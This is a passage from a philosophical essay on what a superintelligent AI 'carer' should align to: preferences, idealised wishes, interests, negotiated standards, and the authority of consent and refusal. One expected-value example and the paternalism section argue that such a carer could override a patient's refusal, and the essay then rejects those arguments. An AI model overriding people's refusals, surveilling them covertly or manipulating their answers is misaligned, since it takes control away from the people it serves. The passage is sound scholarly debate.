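| His statement and ten purchases | 0.03 per cent |

After ten packets, the carer is almost certain that he does not want to stop. It has counted each purchase as a separate decision, although all ten may come from one addiction. It could correct this by giving purchases a lower β, but it would first need to know that they are unreliable, and it cannot learn that from his behaviour alone.

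Russell thinks machines need to take account of how people actually think, because a machine that assumed people were perfectly rational might conclude that the loser of a chess game had wanted to lose. A carer can learn from his principles where to look for evidence, but not how far to trust each kind. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adds that preferences may be misinformed, harmful or adaptive, and that someone can click on a link without benefiting from it. Gabriel also points out that everyday choices reveal little about what people would want in an emergency.

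### What people would want if they knew more

Following idealised preferences would let a carer correct for ignorance. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines a man who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without helping him. Many requests are similarly guesses about how to get something else, which is the best reason for a carer to look beyond them.

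Yudkowsky applies this idea to all of humanity. His coherent extrapolated volition is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be and had developed further together. A superintelligence would act on these wishes where they agreed. Yudkowsky was still revising the proposal when he published it. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes it as a goal only for people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with complicated targets.

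He suggests three measures of how far to trust a prediction of someone's idealised wants:

- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the predicted want to the person as they are now.
- Spread is how unpredictable the want is.
- Muddle is how far the person's wishes contradict one another, as when someone wants a banana only while they do not have one.

Fred's wish for box B scores low on all three, because he would ask for it as soon as he knew where the diamond was. If a carer predicts that an accountant would want to become a monk after 20 years of reflection, the distance is much greater, and the spread probably is too.

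Yudkowsky would more readily let the wishes of our distant future selves prevent an action than justify one. If those selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we cannot understand, he thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop anyone destroying it all.

The main objection is that the person cannot check the prediction. If the carer says a wiser Fred would want to leave his wife, the real Fred can protest, but the carer can reply that he is not yet wise enough to see why. *Coherent extrapolated dreaming* argues that we lack a theory of what is capable of becoming wise. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a simulated Fred has grown wiser or just become someone else. Gabriel adds that even a rational, fully informed person may want to harm themselves or others.

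### Serving people's interests

A carer could instead promote things that are good for nearly everyone. Gabriel's examples include health, security, education, autonomy and social relationships. Promoting these would protect people who are addicted, or whose wants have shrunk to fit a deprived life. Gabriel also thinks people disagree relatively little about what belongs on the list.

They disagree more about how much each item matters. A mountaineer may accept a serious risk of death to climb, and a list that includes both safety and autonomy does not settle whether a carer should stop her. Health is easier to measure than autonomy, so a carer that wanted a precise score could give health too much weight.

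Serving interests can also be wrong when several people are involved. In one of Gabriel's examples, a society could avert violence by scapegoating an innocent person. This might serve the society's collective interest, but it would still be wrong. The carer therefore needs principles for handling conflicts between people, as well as a list of what is good for each of them.

### Standards for the carer's role

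In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that an AI should follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on. They doubt that preferences can be the basic target of alignment. People often construct a preference when they have to choose, and they may have no common scale for comparing the values they draw on, so there may be no complete ranking for an AI to discover.

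For a general assistant, they suggest starting from the ideal of a good human assistant. A good assistant does not assume it knows what someone wants. It helps them make hard choices without deciding for them, lets their values change without manipulating them, and may refuse to harm others. We already judge doctors similarly. A doctor has to explain a treatment and respect the patient's answer, but does not have to maximise the patient's satisfaction with life.

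The best argument for this approach is that people can agree on rules for a carer without agreeing on what welfare is. A hedonist and someone who values healthy functioning might both want a rule against secretly drugging people. Gabriel similarly argues that the task is to find principles people can fairly endorse despite their moral disagreements, not to identify the true moral theory. Such principles could combine several of his targets, for instance by letting people direct the AI as they like unless it would harm someone else.

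The standards are only as good as the agreement behind them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave open whether an agreement is fair if everyone gains from a fair starting point, or only if people can also justify it to one another as reasonable persons. Both conditions are hard to meet if the carer already controls everyone's food and housing. Babies and people with severe dementia cannot negotiate.

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that AI save effort by approximating the agreement people would reach. This makes the approach more practical, but a carer can predict the agreement wrongly, just as it can be wrong about a wiser Fred.

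Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would also object to a single carer. They favour many AI systems with different roles, partly because one system that managed everyone's welfare would concentrate immense power.

### Speech as evidence and speech as authority

A patient's words can give or withdraw permission as well as provide evidence. When she says "that injection will hurt", she is predicting how she will feel, and the nurse may know better. But if she says "you may not inject me", she is withdrawing permission, and the nurse still may not inject her even if she is wrong about the pain. Consent has a similar effect, since operating on a patient with her permission is quite different from operating without it.

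No choice test can establish informed consent. Rushen's sheep grew reluctant to run towards electrical restraint, which was evidence that they disliked it and a reason not to use it, but they could not consider a proposal to restrain them and forbid it. Some zoos train animals to offer a limb for an injection and stop if the animal pulls away. This gives the animals some control, but they do not know what the injection is for, so their cooperation is not informed consent.

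A carer that treats refusals only as evidence will sometimes have reason to override them. Suppose a treatment is worth 10 to a patient if it suits her and −10 if it does not. The carer thinks it suits her with probability *p*, which is at least a half. She makes the right decision with probability *q*, whether or not it suits her.

- If the carer treats her without asking, the expected value is 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 10(2*p* − 1).
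- If the carer lets her decide, the expected value is 10*pq* − 10(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), or 10(*p* + *q* − 1).

Letting her decide is better only if she is more likely to be right than the carer (*q* > *p*). If she is right 90 per cent of the time and the carer is 60 per cent sure, letting her decide is worth 5 and treating her without asking is worth 2. If the carer is 99 per cent sure, the figures are 8.9 and 9.8, so the carer should treat her without asking.

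Russell's machine has a reason to defer because it is uncertain about what people want. In this example, the carer loses that reason once it understands the patient's preferences better than she does, as a superintelligent carer might often do. If her refusal has authority, the carer has to stop even then.

### Capacity and refusal in medicine

Doctors often know more than their patients, so medical law has had to settle when patients can still decide for themselves. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires doctors to assume that an adult can make their own decisions unless there is evidence otherwise. A person has the capacity to make a decision if they can understand the relevant information, retain it long enough, weigh it up and communicate their choice. An unwise choice does not show that they lack capacity.

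If a patient with capacity refuses treatment, doctors generally cannot give it just because it would help, although separate laws allow some compulsory treatment for mental disorders. If a patient lacks capacity, doctors act in the patient's best interests and take account of their wishes and feelings.

In 1993 the High Court applied this protection even to a man with paranoid schizophrenia who was held in a secure hospital. He had developed gangrene in his foot and refused an amputation, although a surgeon thought he had at most a 15 per cent chance of surviving without one. He falsely believed that he had had a great career in medicine, but the court found that he understood the advice about his leg and ruled that doctors could not amputate without his consent. He survived with other treatment.

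The law gives refusals more force than requests. A patient can turn down an operation but usually cannot make a surgeon perform one. Yudkowsky makes a related distinction when discussing predictions of what people would want. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, he thinks other people should accept Fred's decision, because our predictions are unreliable and we are too eager to interfere for other people's good. But he does not think a genie would help Fred by warning him about a deadly wish and then granting it. Fred is asking the genie for something, whereas someone who refuses treatment is only asking to be left alone.

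### The reply from paternalism

A paternalist can reply that patients need a right to refuse because doctors make mistakes and may have interests of their own. A superintelligent carer that means well would be less prone to both problems. If a woman refuses an operation that the carer knows would give her many good years, it may seem cruel to let her die for the sake of a rule that people designed to restrain worse carers.

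Knowing what an operation will do does not give a carer the right to decide about it. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) quotes the philosopher Philip Pettit, who considers paternalism a form of domination. In Pettit's view, someone who interferes based on their own interpretation of your interests is replacing your will with theirs, even if they do it for your benefit. Robert Sparrow argues on similar grounds that even a kind superintelligence would be our master.

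Luck replies that Sparrow's argument would also give us a reason not to want a perfectly good God to exist, since we could not stop such a God from interfering in our choices. People who would welcome such a God have to reject some part of the argument, and might then accept a friendly superintelligence too.

This is a reasonable challenge to the claim that being in someone's power is always bad. It gives less support to paternalism, because Luck's argument allows for a God who never intervenes. Someone could accept living with a carer that has the power to operate on them by force and still object strongly if it used that power.

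### A smoker who wants to stop

A carer that relies on choices might keep supplying cigarettes to the man who buys them but says he wants to stop. A carer that serves his interests would help him stop, but it would do the same to a smoker who had never wanted to. A carer that follows his idealised preferences would probably help him stop too, since he already has a reason to stop and more information about his health is unlikely to remove it.

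Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, stress the importance of meta-preferences, or preferences about one's own preferences. The man may want a cigarette and also want to be free of the craving. The second want is a judgement about the first, so the two do not count equally for and against smoking. His statement is good evidence that he would welcome help, and the carer could offer nicotine patches or suggest a walk at the time he usually buys a packet.

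The case is harder if he tells the carer to refuse him cigarettes from now on, then demands one a week later. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar conflict. Alice, who has health problems, tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, but later asks it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. They leave open which request it should follow.

English law favours the present decision in a comparable case. Someone can refuse a treatment in advance, in case they later lose capacity, but can withdraw the refusal at any time while they still have capacity. If a craving does not remove the smoker's capacity, the same principle would let him change his mind. While he is calm, the carer could still suggest a rule that it will wait a day before acting on such a demand, since a craving might pass in that time but a real change of mind would probably last.

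### A contented person with high stress readings

Suppose a woman says she is content, but her cortisol has been high for months. She did not choose her cortisol level, so it does not fit easily into Jeon and colleagues' method, which interprets people's actions as choices between options. A carer that serves her interests would have a reason to investigate even if she felt fine, because high cortisol could be a sign of disease.

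In practice, the positions largely support the same first step. The carer should tell her about the reading and offer her a medical test, as a good doctor would. Nearly everyone would want to know, so the carer does not have to predict what a distant, wiser version of her would want.

If the tests find nothing, her report is better evidence of how she feels than her cortisol is, because researchers learned how cortisol relates to feelings mostly by asking people how they felt. The carer should not secretly give her a drug to lower her cortisol, because the drug might do that without improving her life.

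Her contentment could still be an adaptation to her circumstances, especially if she has few alternatives. Dawkins's caged hens chose differently after a few minutes outdoors, and a carer could similarly offer the woman a month somewhere else. If she comes back and still says she is content, her report deserves more weight. If she declines, the carer learns less, but it has no reason to move her by force.

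### A calm and informed refusal

Suppose a woman of 70 refuses an operation that would probably give her five more good years. She can explain what it involves and what will happen without it, and nobody is putting pressure on her. She says she has spent enough of her life in hospitals.

A carer that serves her interests would probably favour operating, unless it gave autonomy a great deal of weight. A carer that learns from behaviour would count her refusal as strong evidence, but other evidence, such as her obvious enjoyment of her grandchildren, could outweigh it. A carer that follows idealised preferences would have to say that she would agree if she were wiser. This is harder to justify for her than for Fred, because she isn't missing a fact.

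The clearest guide is medical practice, where her refusal decides the matter. The carer can check that she has understood, ask whether something other than the operation is bothering her and offer to discuss it again, but it should not keep arguing until she gives in. A superintelligent carer might be able to talk almost anyone into almost anything, and consent obtained that way would have little authority.

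Some people who refuse treatment would have been glad afterwards if someone had overruled them. Under this rule, a superintelligent carer will let some of them die, even though it might be able to predict who they are. The rule might not apply if the woman refused because she believed that the surgeon was a ghost, since she might then lack capacity. If she had a dangerous infection, other people's safety would matter too.

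### A person who knows the carer is listening

A man may say all is well only because the carer is listening, for example because he fears losing his flat if he complains or does not want a long conversation about his mood. Russell notes that people in his framework act differently because the machine is present. This can be useful, since they may try to teach it what they want, but they may also perform for it.

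Watching a man in care more closely may not help the carer judge his welfare. If he knows that the carer responds to every sigh, he may learn to sigh when he wants something and hold it back when he wants to be left alone. The carer would also be unable to compare this with how he behaves when nobody is watching.

Surveillance can change what people do even when they have nothing to hide. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell after June 2013, when the public learned about mass surveillance by the American government. Reading those articles was legal. Other events may have contributed to the fall, but we would expect it if people avoided subjects that might look suspicious.

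To keep answers anonymous, survey researchers sometimes ask people to toss a coin in private. Those who get heads answer "yes" whatever the truth, and those who get tails answer honestly. If the question is "are you afraid to complain?" and 60 per cent say yes, about 50 percentage points come from people who got heads. The other 10 come from the half who answered honestly, so about 20 per cent of people are afraid. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" was honest, but the method works only if people believe the carer cannot see the coin.

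With this approach, the carer would learn that some people are afraid, but not whether this man is. For the carer to learn that, he may need to talk to someone where the carer cannot overhear, such as an independent human advocate who passes on only what he agrees to share. A carer that follows agreed standards could promise not to listen to these conversations, but one that wants as much evidence as possible would be tempted to, and people who suspected this would stop talking freely.

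### Conitzer's ants

In these four cases, people at least understand the options. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines a case where those being served could not. Ants have somehow got humans to serve them, as people hope to get superintelligent AI to serve humans. The humans are supposed to do what the ants would want, in terms of the ants' own concepts, and seven short fictional memoirs describe how this might go.

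In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the ants and kill anteaters, but never study the world, so they cannot stop a disease that destroys the colonies. In the second, they enjoy killing anteaters so much that they farm them. In the fifth, they understand the disease but may act only in ways the ants could recognise. They lead infected ants away from the others but cannot use an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse.

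The final memoir is by an engineer who works on spaceships for ants. The ships accelerate some ants to nearly the speed of light, so that time passes more slowly for them and they can watch other colonies develop quickly. The Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has decided that the ants would probably want this. It gave up asking them long ago, and its members now disagree about how to interpret the little that ants can communicate and other observations.

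The council is trying to follow the ants' idealised preferences, but Conitzer doubts that its question has an answer, because the ants would have to be different from what they are to understand the flight. The council could instead decide to maximise their pleasure minus their pain, but this would mostly reflect its own view of what is good for ants.

An animal can have wants that apply to an option it has never encountered. Arey's sows farrowed on straw when it became available, presumably because they already had an urge to build a nest. Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, a hunter-gatherer from a remote community who does not know what a paperclip or a solar system is. Fred would still not want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips, because he wants to live and this would kill him.

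These examples work because the new option affects something that the sow or Fred already cares about. If a person could not understand even an option's main effects, their present wants might not count for or against it. The carer could ask what a more intelligent version of the person would choose. But there may be many ways to make someone more intelligent, and the resulting people could want different things. There may be nothing about the original person that makes one of them the right one to consult.

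People may never be in quite the ants' position, because we can learn from explanations. Conitzer considers whether, with enough effort and help, we could understand a superintelligent AI's options well enough to contribute to its decisions. He is not confident that we could, and suggests that quantum physics may already be near the limit of what people can grasp.

Unlike ants, people can also refuse something because they do not understand it. But a carer that needed informed consent for everything would have to withhold any benefit that nobody could understand, like the humans who could not use the antifungal drug. Parents can consent to a vaccine for a baby who does not know what a disease is, but humanity has no parent to consent for it. People could give the carer general permission to prevent certain harms, such as deadly epidemics, by methods they do not understand. They would then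 be trusting its character and record instead of judging each method.

### What greater intelligence would not solve

A superintelligent carer could remove much of the error from its measurements by using better sensors, learning how each person uses a rating scale and noticing when someone's memory of last month does not match what they said at the time. But greater accuracy helps only if there is something definite to measure.

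Someone deciding whether to become a lawyer or a musician may not yet prefer either. Even a perfect brain scan might then show only that she is undecided. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have the carer help her make an informed choice without pretending to know which career is better. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), which builds on Russell's framework, likewise argues that safe AI must allow for incomplete preferences. The carer should therefore leave both careers open to her, even if it can predict which she will choose.

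Greater intelligence could make it harder for the carer to avoid influencing the answers it receives. A human interviewer may bias an answer without realising it, but a carer that could predict the effect of each wording would partly choose the answer by choosing the wording. People outside its control could reduce this problem by writing the questions in advance, though they would still have to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. Franklin and colleagues distinguish permissible changes in preferences from manipulation, but a carer cannot make that distinction just by measuring people more accurately.

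The carer would also have to monitor people extensively to be this accurate, and monitoring can make their lives worse. They lose privacy and may stop speaking freely. If the carer meets every need before they notice it, they may also get less practice at deciding things for themselves. Russell worries about a future in which machines manage our civilisation and people gradually become enfeebled.

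Before measuring something, the carer should ask whether the result would change what it does and whether the person agrees to the measurement. A man with a heart condition might gladly wear a monitor that can call an ambulance but not want a microphone in his kitchen.
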